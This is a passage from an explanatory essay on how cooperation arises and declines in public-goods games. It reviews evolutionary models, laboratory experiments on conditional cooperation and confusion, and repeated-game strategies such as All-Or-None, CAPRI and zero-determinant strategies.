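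This is a fair amount of cooperation, but nobody gains from it. Over a full cycle each type earns σ on average, which is what everyone would earn if the public good did not exist. In the example σ is 1, whereas everyone would earn 2 if all contributed. Making the public good more productive doesn't help either. The share of contributors among those who take part averages σ/(r − 1), so raising r from 3 to 3.5 lowers it from 50% to 40%. With a higher return, fewer contributors are enough to make taking part as attractive as staying out.

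The result also depends on what loners do and earn. Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024), in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, let non-participants help or harm the public good. In groups of five with r = 3, cooperation survived only if non-participants earned something and did no harm. It did best when they had little or no effect on the pool, and disappeared when they gave participants much more than they earned themselves. Chance also works against cooperation in finite populations, where *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates* (2008) reports that loners usually take over. Even so, the option to stay out can keep a population from getting stuck in universal free-riding, and later models use it as a path to punishment.

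### Neighbours and networks

Players who interact only with their neighbours no longer meet a random sample of the population. If they also copy successful neighbours, contributors tend to form clusters and share most of their pools with each other.

A square grid shows how much this can help. Hauert and colleagues placed one player on each square and let each play in nine overlapping groups of nine, one centred on her own square and one on each of the eight squares around it. Imagine a straight border with only contributors on one side and only free-riders on the other. A contributor at the border belongs to groups that contain six contributors on average. She pays 1 into each of her nine groups and earns 6r − 9 in total. The free-rider opposite her belongs to groups with three contributors on average and earns 3r. The contributor is ahead if

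6r − 9 > 3r, which means r > 3

Free-riders at the border copy their most successful neighbour, so if that neighbour contributes, they start contributing too and the cluster grows. In a well-mixed population with groups of nine, the multiplication factor r would have to exceed 9 for contributing to spread.

The exact threshold depends on how players learn. When they copied any better-off neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, contributors needed an r of about 3.9 to survive. They therefore died out at r = 3.8, although they thrived at that value under the first rule. When players could stay out of the game for an income of 1, contributors persisted whenever r was above 2. But when r was low, the population earned less on average than if everyone had stayed out.

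In real networks, some people have many more contacts than others. In simulations, this inequality raises cooperation, especially when each contributor spends the same total amount and divides it among all her groups, so that someone in twenty groups pays a twentieth of the total into each. Well-connected players also have more influence. When others copy a well-connected contributor, her groups fill with contributors and her income rises, which attracts more imitators. A well-connected free-rider's income collapses when others copy her, because her groups fill with free-riders.

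In a structured population, a free-rider still earns more than the contributors in the same group, so the dilemma remains. When contributors take over the population, the outcome can be fully efficient. But these results depend on players copying successful neighbours, and experiments with people on networks have found less cooperation than such simulations produce.

### Fort's agents without memory

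The physicist H. Fort changed only how agents adjust their behaviour, keeping the payoffs and random meetings the same. In Fort's *Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory*, a thousand agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of the public-goods game. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. The agents can't recognise each other and carry no labels marking them as cooperators or defectors.

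Each agent cooperates with some probability p. After a round, it estimates what it should have earned, assuming that its partner also cooperates with probability p, and compares this estimate with its income. For these payoffs, the estimate is 1 + 3p − p². If the agent earned at least that much, it raises p to a random value between p and 1. If it earned less, it lowers p to a random value between 0 and p. Average cooperation in the simulations was 50%, and average income was 2.25, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

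These agents use more information than the title suggests: the whole payoff table, their latest income and their own p, which sums up their past experience. Since the estimate lies between 1 and 3, an agent is satisfied when its partner cooperated and dissatisfied when its partner defected (unless p is exactly 0). As Fort acknowledges, agents therefore cooperate more after meeting a cooperator and less after meeting a defector. This is a form of reciprocity, although the agent directs it at the next stranger rather than the partner who prompted it.

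The 50% figure may also reflect the agents' starting probabilities more than the rule. Fort assigned these at random, with an average of 50%. When two agents meet, the more cooperative one lowers its p by half the difference between them on average, and the other raises its p by the same amount, so average cooperation has no tendency to rise or fall.

A second model does pull agents towards 50% cooperation. In Fort's *Cooperation and Self-Regulation in a Model of Agents Playing Different Games*, satisfied agents keep their p, and dissatisfied agents shift theirs away from the action they just took. With the same payoffs, a cooperator who meets a defector becomes less cooperative, while two defectors who meet both become more cooperative. These changes balance when p is 50%. The same rule would produce 50% cooperation in a two-player linear public-goods game, and half the gain from full cooperation.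 Cooperation falls to zero in prisoner's dilemmas where two defectors together earn more than a cooperator and a defector do, because mutual defection then satisfies agents with a low p.

The dilemma remains in both models, because in a population that cooperates half the time, an agent that always defected would earn 3 on average, while the others earn about 2.25. Cooperation lasts because every agent must follow the same rule and cannot switch to a more profitable one. Fort notes that if successful agents instead became less cooperative, in order to exploit the others, the model would behave like ordinary selection on payoffs and cooperation would die out.

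## What do people do when they cannot punish or build a reputation?

Experimenters can't remove a person's memory or foresight, so they can only change the situation, for example by giving players new groupmates every round or by hiding what the others contributed. In the standard laboratory game, players sit at separate screens and never learn who is in their group. Each round they receive money, often 20 tokens, and choose how much of it to put into a shared pool. They usually then see their own earnings or what the group contributed, and play again. They can't talk to, fine or reward each other.

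*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) collected 237 games of this kind, with 17,940 players in groups of 2 to 100. Players contributed 49% of their money on average in the first round. Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, which would bring a typical game down to about 27% by round ten. Contributions usually rise if players can punish each other. We need to explain both why contributions start so high without punishment and why they then fall.

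Groups vary widely around the average. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) describes ten-round games among 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. The villagers played in fixed, anonymous groups of five and earned between $3.75 and $11.09, in a region where people earn about $2 a day. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, which rarely converged again. If about 60% of players contributed more than average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to finish high. Players left the high path more often than they returned to it.

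Researchers disagree about what drives these patterns. Players may contribute to encourage others to do the same, they may want to contribute as long as others do, or they may not realise at first that contributing costs them money. All three explanations could be partly true.

### Contributing to influence the others

A selfish player can have reason to contribute early if her groupmates respond. For example, in the four-player game with r = 1.6, each of the other three might contribute whatever the rest of the group averaged in the previous round. If she puts in one extra token, she loses 0.6. In the next round, each groupmate sees an average that is a third of a token higher and contributes a third of a token more. The pool gains one token, and she gets back 0.4. The groupmates also respond to each other's increases, which returns another 0.27 to her in the round after that.

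She is therefore ahead after two rounds. In a ten-round game, she does best by contributing in the first eight rounds and free-riding in the last two. But if one of her groupmates never contributes, an extra token returns less than 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts, so she should free-ride from the start.

The strategic reason to contribute largely disappears when players get new groupmates every round. Economists call players in fixed groups partners and players in reshuffled groups strangers, and the strategic explanation predicts that partners contribute more. James Andreoni compared the two in 1988 and found the opposite. When he and Rachel Croson later reviewed 13 such comparisons, partners contributed more in five, strangers contributed more in four, and there was no difference in the other four. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000)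 found that partners contributed more when nobody could punish, but contributions fell in both kinds of group.

Reshuffling may change how people play more than these averages suggest. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) lists the results of earlier attempts to sort players into types. In one, by Fallucci and colleagues, 58% of players in fixed groups were reciprocators and 9% were selfish strategists, compared with 25% and 52% in reshuffled groups. Some players who look like reciprocators in fixed groups may therefore be contributing to keep cooperation going in later rounds. However, these percentages come from a statistical model that left 32% of players in fixed groups and 22% of those in reshuffled groups unclassified.

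#### The restart effect

Andreoni also surprised players after the last round by telling them they would play again. Contributions jumped immediately and stayed up longer among partners. The jump is hard to explain by learning alone, because people who had learned that contributing costs them money should not have forgotten it. Partners had a strategic reason to start contributing again, since they would be playing together again, but contributions also rose among strangers, who had no such reason.

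Later experiments partly support the strategic explanation. The restart effect disappears when players can't see each other's contributions, and so can't influence each other. But it still occurs when people know that their groupmates are computers programmed to reproduce human decisions, so at least some of those who start contributing again seem to misunderstand the game.

### Contributing if the others do

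We can't tell from ordinary play whether someone who contributes little is selfish or just expects little from the others. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used the strategy method to separate the two. Players first choose an ordinary contribution. They then fill in a table that states how much they would contribute if the others gave 0 tokens on average, 1 token, 2 tokens, and so on up to 20. The table sets the contribution of one randomly chosen group member, and the rest give their ordinary contributions, so any entry in the table can affect how much money players earn.

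The players meet only once, so a selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing, whatever the others contribute. About a third of the participants were free-riders of this kind. Half were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. A meta-analysis that Hausladen and colleagues cite found 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free-riders and 10.4% triangle cooperators, whose contributions rise with those of the others up to a point and then fall.

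Conditional cooperation can explain the decline even if nobody is a free-rider. Suppose four players each contribute 10 tokens in the first round and after that give 90% of what the others averaged in the previous round. They contribute 9 tokens in the second round, 8.1 in the third and 3.9 in the tenth. Each player wants to give only slightly less than the others, but because they all do this, the average falls every round. If they gave 94%, contributions would decline at about the average rate in Burton-Chellew and West's collection.

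Free-riders speed up the decline. If one of the four members never contributes and the other three each match the average of the rest of the group, each contributor sees an average a third below her own contribution. Contributions then fall by a third every round, from 10 tokens to about 0.3 in round ten. Contributions in real groups fall much more slowly, so people who match must adjust gradually or make some allowance for a bad round.

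Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested which of these processes matters more. They collected each participant's table, then had the participants play ten ordinary rounds in reshuffled groups and asked what they expected the others to contribute. They concluded that contributions declined mainly because many people want to contribute less than others do, and that changing beliefs and the mixture of types mattered less. On this account, everyone in a group can end up free-riding even if most of them are not selfish.

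The account works best if people's tables stay the same throughout the game, but they sometimes change. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) tracked such choices over an anonymous repeated game. A significant fraction of the conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, while few people changed in the other direction. Some players may have become less willing to cooperate, or may have realized that they could earn more by free-riding.

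In the Honduran games, when chance gave a player groupmates who had contributed one unit more in the previous round, the player contributed about one unit more in the next. Such close matching would make contributions erode slowly, which could help explain why groups that started high stayed high. But groupmates who contribute more also raise a player's earnings, and someone who cares only about earnings might respond to the higher earnings.

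### Learning that contributing costs money

In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) separated concern for others from confusion by comparing the standard game with one in which a person's groupmates were computers. They attributed contributions in the computer game to confusion, though they acknowledged that a player might have been trying to save the experimenters money. On this measure, confusion accounted for about half of all contributions in the standard game, and its decline over the rounds could explain the whole decline in contributions.

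Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people fill in the strategy-method table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that would contribute at random. The share of conditional cooperators was 76% with humans and 69% with computers. Average contributions to computers were 89% as large as those to humans. A fair-minded person who understood the game would match human groupmates and give the computers nothing, but only 7% of participants did this.

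The table itself may prompt people to match. When the experimenters filled in every box with 20 tokens beforehand and let participants change the entries, only one of 64 people gave nothing to the computers throughout. People may also understand the payoffs but follow a habit of reciprocity from everyday life. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that such a habit would also affect how people treat strangers in the laboratory, so contributions there would be poor evidence of what people want.

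#### Earnings or other people's contributions?

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) kept human groupmates but varied what players saw. The 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with r = 1.6.

| What players saw after each round | Change in contributions per round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about −1.0 points |
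| Groupmates' contributions | −1.9 points |
| Their own earnings | −3.6 points |
| Both | about −3.4 points |

Contributions fell faster when the experimenters showed players their own earnings as well as their groupmates' contributions, even though players could have worked out the earnings from the contributions. This is strong evidence that many players had not understood the payoffs. Only 25% of participants knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 60% said they had mainly wanted to earn as much as possible or more than others, and 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

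Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that seeing groupmates' contributions had a small or negligible effect, because the difference between −1.0 and −1.9 was not statistically significant. This conclusion seems too strong, since only 21 groups saw nothing and the results are also compatible with contributions falling two points per round faster when players could see them.

Influencing others also can't be the only reason to contribute, because the groups that saw nothing kept contributing even though nobody in them could respond to anyone else. Selfish players who understood the game would have given nothing, so these players must have contributed out of kindness or confusion.

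#### Why some groups decline faster

Payoff-based learning makes a prediction about when contributions will fall quickly. Burton-Chellew describes a simple learning rule on the news site PsyPost: players whose earnings rise carry on as they were, and players whose earnings fall reverse course. This works poorly if a player's earnings depend mostly on what the others do. Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as the share of the possible variation in her payoff that she controls herself:

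influence = (1 − r/n) / ((1 − r/n) + (r/n)(n − 1))

In the four-player game, a player's own choice can change her payoff by 0.6 and the other three players' choices can change it by 1.2, so her influence, meaning her share of the total, is one third. In a group of ten with the same marginal return, her influence is one seventh, and she will find it much harder to notice what contributing costs her. Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster when players had more influence. Influence mattered less when players could see their groupmates' payoffs and learn by comparison.

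Group size and the marginal return should not affect players who simply match each other's contributions. Burton-Chellew and West also tested more flexible versions, such as one in which cooperators are more patient when contributions do more good, but none predicted the declines as well as learning did. These comparisons assume that the mix of free-riders and conditional cooperators does not depend on group size or the marginal return. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) offers some support for this assumption, reporting that a higher marginal return did not significantly raise contributions when people played only once. But a one-time game can't show whether people are slower to give up on a more valuable public good.

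Games in which r is greater than n are another test, because neither selfishness nor kindness is then a reason to hold back. In ten such games, people at first contributed only 66% on average. Confusion can explain this, although a spiteful player might also hold back to stay ahead of the others.

In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber compared the standard game with a version in which players had little information. They found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and concluded that confusion and learning do not fully explain contributions.

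### What the experiments take away

None of these designs removes memory, foresight or reciprocity as cleanly as a mathematical model can.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | Most opportunities to influence or repay the same people | Players remember earlier groups and may treat new groupmates accordingly. In a small session they may also meet again. |
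| Strategy method, played once | Earlier rounds to remember and later rounds to influence | Players can still respond to each possible contribution by the others. |
| No information after each round | Reciprocity, and with it any strategic reason to contribute | Players remember their own choices and may care about the others. |
| Own earnings only | Direct sight of the others' contributions | A player who understands the payoffs can work out what the others gave. |
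| Computers that play at random | Anyone who could benefit from a contribution or respond to it | Players may carry over habits from dealing with people. |
| Black box | The knowledge that other people are involved | Players remember their own inputs and earnings, and learn from them. |

The version without information comes closest to removing reciprocity alone. Players in the black box can't deliberately reciprocate, but they still unknowingly affect each other's earnings. Burton-Chellew and West note that each person's learning therefore changes the conditions in which the others learn. In a one-time game, players can use neither foresight nor memory, so we can't tell from it which of them would have mattered.

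### Can training remove the confusion?

If people contribute to computers only because they misunderstand the game, good instructions should stop them. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants had to answer practice questions correctly before playing. Afterwards, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other failed a question about how to maximise their own payoff. Participants contributed significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mixture of behavioural types also differed between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with other people, and suggest that social norms may be the main reason people contribute to computers.

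Two published replies challenged this conclusion. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point to the wording of the comprehension question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contribute 30 units (zero). Burton-Chellew and colleagues had earlier asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give (no). Anyone who understands the game should get both questions right, but in the second experiment, 74% of participants got the earlier question wrong even after their training.

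Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. This could explain why a selfish person makes an ordinary contribution, but it explains the strategy-method table less well, because the others' contributions there are already fixed. Someone who knows that zero earns the most when the others give 30, but still enters more, is probably giving up money knowingly.

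Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that there was no comparison group with less training, so we can't tell how much the training reduced confusion. They also note that people still contributed substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues respond that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for new experiments, but it doesn't settle how much confusion there was in the hundreds already run.

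Experimenters have also told players which choices maximise their own income and which maximise the group's. This did not significantly change the players' strategy-method tables or their contributions over repeated rounds. The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the confusion hypothesis, in which people contribute only because nobody has made the costs clear to them.

The most plausible explanation is therefore a mixture of confusion and social preferences. Hausladen and colleagues write that many researchers accept some combination of the two, but that there is still no consensus. In their own analysis of 50,390 decisions by 2,938 players, they also find a type of player that neither explanation fits well. These "switchers", 21.4% of the players, alternate between cooperating and defecting. Because their defections are often brief, a group that permanently stops contributing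 after the first defection may end cooperation unnecessarily.

#### Decline over years

Laboratory games last an hour or two, which may be too short to show whether people tire of cooperating. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took out loans in groups of about five and repaid them monthly. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit.

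Repayment rates started high and declined during each loan. When a group received a new loan, staff reminded the members of their responsibilities, and repayment rates recovered. Among groups that continued to another loan, the share of the scheduled payment they made on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points per month and rose by 4.24 points at the start of each new loan. After each new loan began, the decline was faster than before.

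Sabin and colleagues argue that learning and strategy don't explain this pattern. The members had faced the same arrangement before, and some groups repaid most of a loan but still lost their access to credit. In interviews, borrowers spoke of becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying". Unlike anonymous players in a linear public-goods game, borrowers could shame or ostracise members who didn't pay, and they had a selfish reason to pay when their own payment would decide whether the group kept its credit. Even so, the groups found it hard to keep up their repayments.

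## How can members of a group reciprocate, and how much must they remember?

When a member responds to a free-rider by withholding a contribution, this harms the other contributors as much as the free-rider. In a group of n, only 1/(n − 1) of the harm falls on the free-rider, compared with all of it in a pair. The others may also mistake the response for a new defection and start withholding too. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988) and found that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become very restrictive as groups grow.

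Reciprocity is easy to define for two players. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* describes a version of tit-for-tat for a two-player linear game, in which each player contributes the same fraction of her endowment as the other did in the previous round. Both then have a reason to contribute everything. In a larger group, a player also has to decide what to do when only some of the others contributed.

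### Contributing if enough people did

One way to reciprocate in a group is to count contributors. A threshold reciprocator contributes if at least M members of the group, including herself, contributed in the previous round. She only has to remember one number and doesn't need to know who contributed.

In the four-player game with r = 1.6, the sensible values of M are 3 and 4. With M = 2, two players could keep contributing, at a loss of 0.2 each per round, while the others free-ride. With M = 4, a single lapse ends cooperation for good, as with the grim trigger. With M = 3, cooperation ends only if at least two players lapse in the same round. If each player lapses in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts about 1,700 rounds on average with M = 3, compared with 25 with M = 4.

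Unfortunately, players who overlook one mistake also overlook one permanent free-rider. Among three reciprocators with M = 3, she earns 1.2 in every round, twice what she would get by contributing. Suppose a share x of a large population uses this strategy, the rest never contribute, and the games are so long that the first round hardly matters. If nobody makes mistakes, the average payoffs per round are:

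- for a reciprocator, 0.6x³ + 0.2 × 3x²(1 − x), which simplifies to 0.6x²
- for a free-rider, 1.2x³

These payoffs are equal when x is one half. Reciprocators earn more than free-riders when they make up less than half the population and less when they make up more than half, so imitation leads to an even mixture of the two. The average payoff there is 0.15, a quarter of what full cooperation would bring. With M = 4, free-riders in very long games earn almost nothing and reciprocators can take over, but a single mistake then ends cooperation.

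Pinheiro and colleagues report from earlier work that each group size has a value of M that gives cooperation the best chance of evolving. But with any positive value of M, everyone stops contributing once too few people have contributed, and the group starts again only if M people contribute by accident in the same round. With M = 3 and 1% errors, this happens about once in 250,000 rounds.

### All-Or-None

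Threshold reciprocity strategies are a small subset of the strategies that respond to the number of contributors. Pinheiro and colleagues let evolution select among all such strategies, which they wrote as strings of n + 2 bits, with 1 for contributing and 0 for withholding. The first bit gives the opening move, and the rest give the responses to rounds with 0 to n contributors, in order. In a group of four, each strategy has six bits, so there are 64 strategies. For example, 100011 is a threshold reciprocator with M = 3, which opens by contributing and then contributes only after rounds with at least three contributors.

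The strategy 110001, or its equivalent for other group sizes, did best. Pinheiro and colleagues call it All-Or-None because players contribute only after a round in which everybody or nobody contributed. The opening move made little difference. In a two-player game, All-Or-None is the same as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly.

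The group recovers from a mistake by contributing after a round in which everyone free-rode. Suppose all four players are contributing and one withholds by mistake. Because that round wasn't unanimous, all four withhold in the next one. That makes the next round unanimous, so all four then contribute again.

We can work out how much cooperation survives frequent mistakes. If everyone uses All-Or-None, all players intend the same action in any given round, and the round is unanimous if either nobody slips or everybody does. With an error rate of ε, the probability of this is

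(1 − ε)^n + ε^n

Players intend to contribute after every unanimous round, so the share of unanimous rounds is also the share of rounds in which they intend to contribute. At an error rate of 1%, this share is 96% in a group of four but only 37% in a group of 100. At 5%, it is 81% in a group of four and 60% in a group of ten.

Pinheiro and colleagues used a population of 100, groups of two to ten, an error rate of 5%, an average of 25 rounds per game (δ = 0.96), β = 1 and a marginal return of 0.85. At every group size, the population spent at least three quarters of its time using strategies that contribute after a unanimous round, whether everyone or no one had contributed. Responses to mixed rounds were less consistent in larger groups. In groups of five with error rates above 10%, players evolved to be more tolerant and also contributed after nearly unanimous rounds.

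All-Or-None players also resist the gradual spread of unconditional contributors, which can leave a population of reciprocators open to free-riders. If an All-Or-None player in a group with three unconditional contributors fails to contribute once by mistake, the group is never unanimous again. She therefore never resumes contributing, and earns 1.2 per round from the other three players' contributions. The unconditional contributors earn less, so they can't spread by chance.

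#### A harder dilemma

A marginal return of 0.85 makes the dilemma mild, because contributing one unit costs a player only 0.15. In the four-player game with r = 1.6 it costs 0.6, and All-Or-None barely works. A permanent free-rider among three All-Or-None players earns 1.2 in the first round and nothing in the second, when everyone withholds. In the third round the others contribute again and the cycle repeats. She averages 0.6 per round, the same as she would earn by cooperating. A perfectly patient player is therefore indifferent between the two, and anyone less patient prefers to free-ride because the 1.2 comes first.

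In general, the free-rider collects rc(n − 1)/n in every other round. For patient players, this is no better than cooperating if

r(n − 1)/(2n) ≤ r − 1, which means r ≥ 2n/(n + 1)

Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, reach the same bound for a group version of win-stay, lose-shift. For four players the bound is 1.6, so the example is right at it. If players discount the future, the condition is δ ≥ (n − r)/(n(r − 1)), because a defector gains c(1 − r/n) now and loses (r − 1)c in the next round only. With four players, δ must be at least 0.5 when r is 2, but only 0.06 when r is 3.4, the value that matches the marginal return in the simulations. The simulated players had a δ of 0.96, far above that minimum.

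Players can make the strategy more robust by remembering more rounds. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) describes a family of All-Or-None strategies in which players contribute only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous. After a defection, everyone then loses k rounds of cooperation instead of one, and the condition for patient players becomes r ≥ n(k + 1)/(nk + 1). The table gives the consequences for groups of four.

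| Rounds remembered (k) | Lowest r that works for perfectly patient players | Lowest δ that works at r = 1.6 | Share of rounds in which players mean to contribute, with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.62 | 92% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 67% |

Remembering a second round turns a strategy that hardly works into one that reasonably patient players can sustain. Remembering more rounds brings the required δ closer to the grim trigger's 0.5, but each extra round increases the loss from an honest mistake.

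### CAPRI: making the defector pay

When a player in an All-Or-None group fails to contribute by mistake, the other players bear the loss. Over the two rounds the group takes to recover, the player who made the mistake earns 1.2, the same as if nothing had happened, while each of the others earns 0.2 instead of 1.2. A permanent free-rider also does much better than the others, averaging 0.6 per round against their 0.1. This is a serious weakness if people copy whoever is doing best in their group.

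Murase and Baek looked for a strategy without this weakness. Groups that use it should keep cooperating despite rare mistakes, and nobody should be able to earn more in the long run than a groupmate who uses it. They call a strategy that meets both requirements a friendly rival.

It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to use such a strategy. Four players with r = 1.6 can earn at most 2.4 per round between them. If one of them switches to another strategy and earns no more than any of the others, she gets at most a quarter of this, or 0.6, which is what she earned before.

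Their own friendly rival is CAPRI-n, which takes its name from its five rules. (The P stands for "punish", but this means withholding a contribution, so it is retaliation rather than a fine.)

- Cooperate: contribute if everyone contributed in the last round.
- Accept: contribute if nobody has defected more often than you since the last round of full cooperation.
- Punish: withhold if somebody has defected more often than you since then.
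- Recover: contribute if the last round of full cooperation is too long ago to remember, but all players except one contributed in the last round.
- In all other cases, withhold.

The first three rules apply only while the players' totals of remembered defections differ by less than n.

Suppose again that one of four players defects by mistake. In the next round she has one defection and the others have none, so she contributes and they withhold. Everyone has now defected once, so all four contribute in the following round. Cooperation resumes as quickly as with All-Or-None, but the player who made the mistake loses 0.6 in the round when she contributes alone, while the others gain 0.4 each.

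| Strategy of all four players | Two-round payoff of the player who slips | Two-round payoff of each other player | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reciprocator, M = 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Nobody contributes again |
| Threshold reciprocator, M = 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Everyone contributes |
| All-Or-None | 1.2 | 0.2 | Everyone contributes |
| CAPRI-4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Everyone contributes |

Each player would have earned 1.2 over the two rounds if nobody had made a mistake. A permanent free-rider in a CAPRI group earns 1.2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the others don't contribute again until she has made up for the contributions she withheld.

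#### Why the memory has to grow with the group

If Alice, Bob and Charlie have been cooperating and Bob then withholds his contribution, he may be responding to an earlier mistake by Alice or trying to exploit the group. Charlie can tell which only if he remembers earlier rounds. This ambiguity doesn't arise in a pair. Murase and Baek report that a friendly rival in a group of n needs a memory of at least n rounds.

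Players using CAPRI-n must remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is seven in a group of four. Once everyone is free-riding, only the Recover rule can restore cooperation, and this takes n − 1 accidental contributions in the same round. If n − 1 mistakes could also end cooperation, the group might spend much of its time free-riding, so players must be able to repair any sequence of n − 1 mistakes. In the worst case, each new mistake comes just as the group is about to finish repairing the last one. Each repair takes two rounds, so the whole sequence takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and players must remember one more round to know when they last fully cooperated.

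With one mistake per 10,000 decisions, simulated groups cooperated fully 99.9% of the time with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four. CAPRI-3 also took over most of the population when it competed with simpler strategies in three-player games. Murase and Baek then tested it against five million random strategies with the same memory length, and none invaded more often than expected by chance. They have not ruled out such an invader for groups of three or more.

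The guarantees hold when mistakes are extremely rare. With an error rate of 1%, a group of four that had stopped cooperating would wait about 250,000 rounds for the three simultaneous mistakes it needs to start again, and Murase and Baek acknowledge that a realistic error rate could limit the size of the group. Players also have to know who defected and how often, whereas threshold reciprocators and All-Or-None players only need to know how many members cooperated, which is often all that participants in a laboratory game see. Murase and Baek are not very worried about the mental effort, since players mostly need to remember the last round and the differences between the defection totals, but players must still keep a record for every member of the group.

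### What can one player enforce alone?

All these strategies depend on many players using them. In 2012, however, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a single player in a repeated two-player game can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. She does this by choosing how likely she is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, so she needs to remember only that round. Such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix algebra behind them. Pan, Hao and colleagues extended them to groups in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015).

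One type fixes the total payoff of everybody else. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, a player could contribute with these probabilities:

| Her own last action | 0 others contributed | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Withheld | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The other three then earn a total of 1.2 per round in the long run, no matter what they do. If they always contribute, she contributes half the time, and if they never contribute, she ends up contributing in every round. They get 0.4 each in both cases. With other probabilities she could fix their total anywhere between 0.6 and 1.2. But this control doesn't promote cooperation, because the others gain nothing as a group by contributing.

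It also becomes harder in larger groups. If r is above n/(n − 2), she would need probabilities below 0 or above 1. This limit on r is 2 for four players, 1.25 for ten and about 1.02 for a hundred.

A second type is extortion, where the player keeps her payoff at a fixed multiple of the others' total. In the four-player example this multiple can be at most 2, so she can earn up to six times the others' average. A player who never contributes reaches the same ratio when the other three contribute, since she earns 1.2 and they earn 0.2 each. If r stays at 1.6 and the group grows, the highest possible ratio of her payoff to the others' average falls towards 2.7.

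Li and Hao asked whether one player can make full cooperation the best available outcome for each of the others, which matters more for cooperation. She can do this only if r is more than n/2. Suppose one member free-rides, our player responds by withholding forever, and everybody else contributes unconditionally. The free-rider still shares in n − 2 contributions. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, this gives the free-rider 0.8 per round, more than the 0.6 from full cooperation, so one person's retaliation can't deter her. In a group of four, a single player can fix the others' total payoff when r is no higher than 2, and enforce cooperation when it is higher. In a group of ten, she can fix their total payoff only when r is no higher than 1.25 and enforce cooperation only when it is above 5, so between those values she can do neither.

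Enforcement also depends on the other players finding their best response. Li and Hao simulated this in three-player games with r = 2, using agents that learn by trial and error. When two players used win-stay, lose-shift, the third soon learned to contribute. When only one player used it and the other two learned independently, cooperation collapsed, although full cooperation would have been best for both learners. Each learner was adapting to another whose behavior was also changing. Cooperation returned when the two learners formed an alliance and learned together.

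### Does more memory help?

Pan and colleagues prove that a player with a long memory has no advantage over players with short memories in infinitely repeated games. If longer memory helps, it must do so by changing which kinds of cooperation a group can sustain, or how easily those kinds evolve.

Stewart and Plotkin (2015), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, studied how many strategies are robust. A strategy is robust if selection doesn't favour any rival once everybody uses it. They found that longer memory increases the share of robust strategies that are cooperative, while larger groups reduce it. Longer memory doesn't make an individual robust strategy harder to replace, but it makes random mutation more likely to produce a cooperative one.

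Stewart and Plotkin then let memory length evolve in a population of ten with r = 1.2. When the players met in pairs, their memories grew longer, cooperation replaced defection, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in a single group, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection stayed more common than cooperation.

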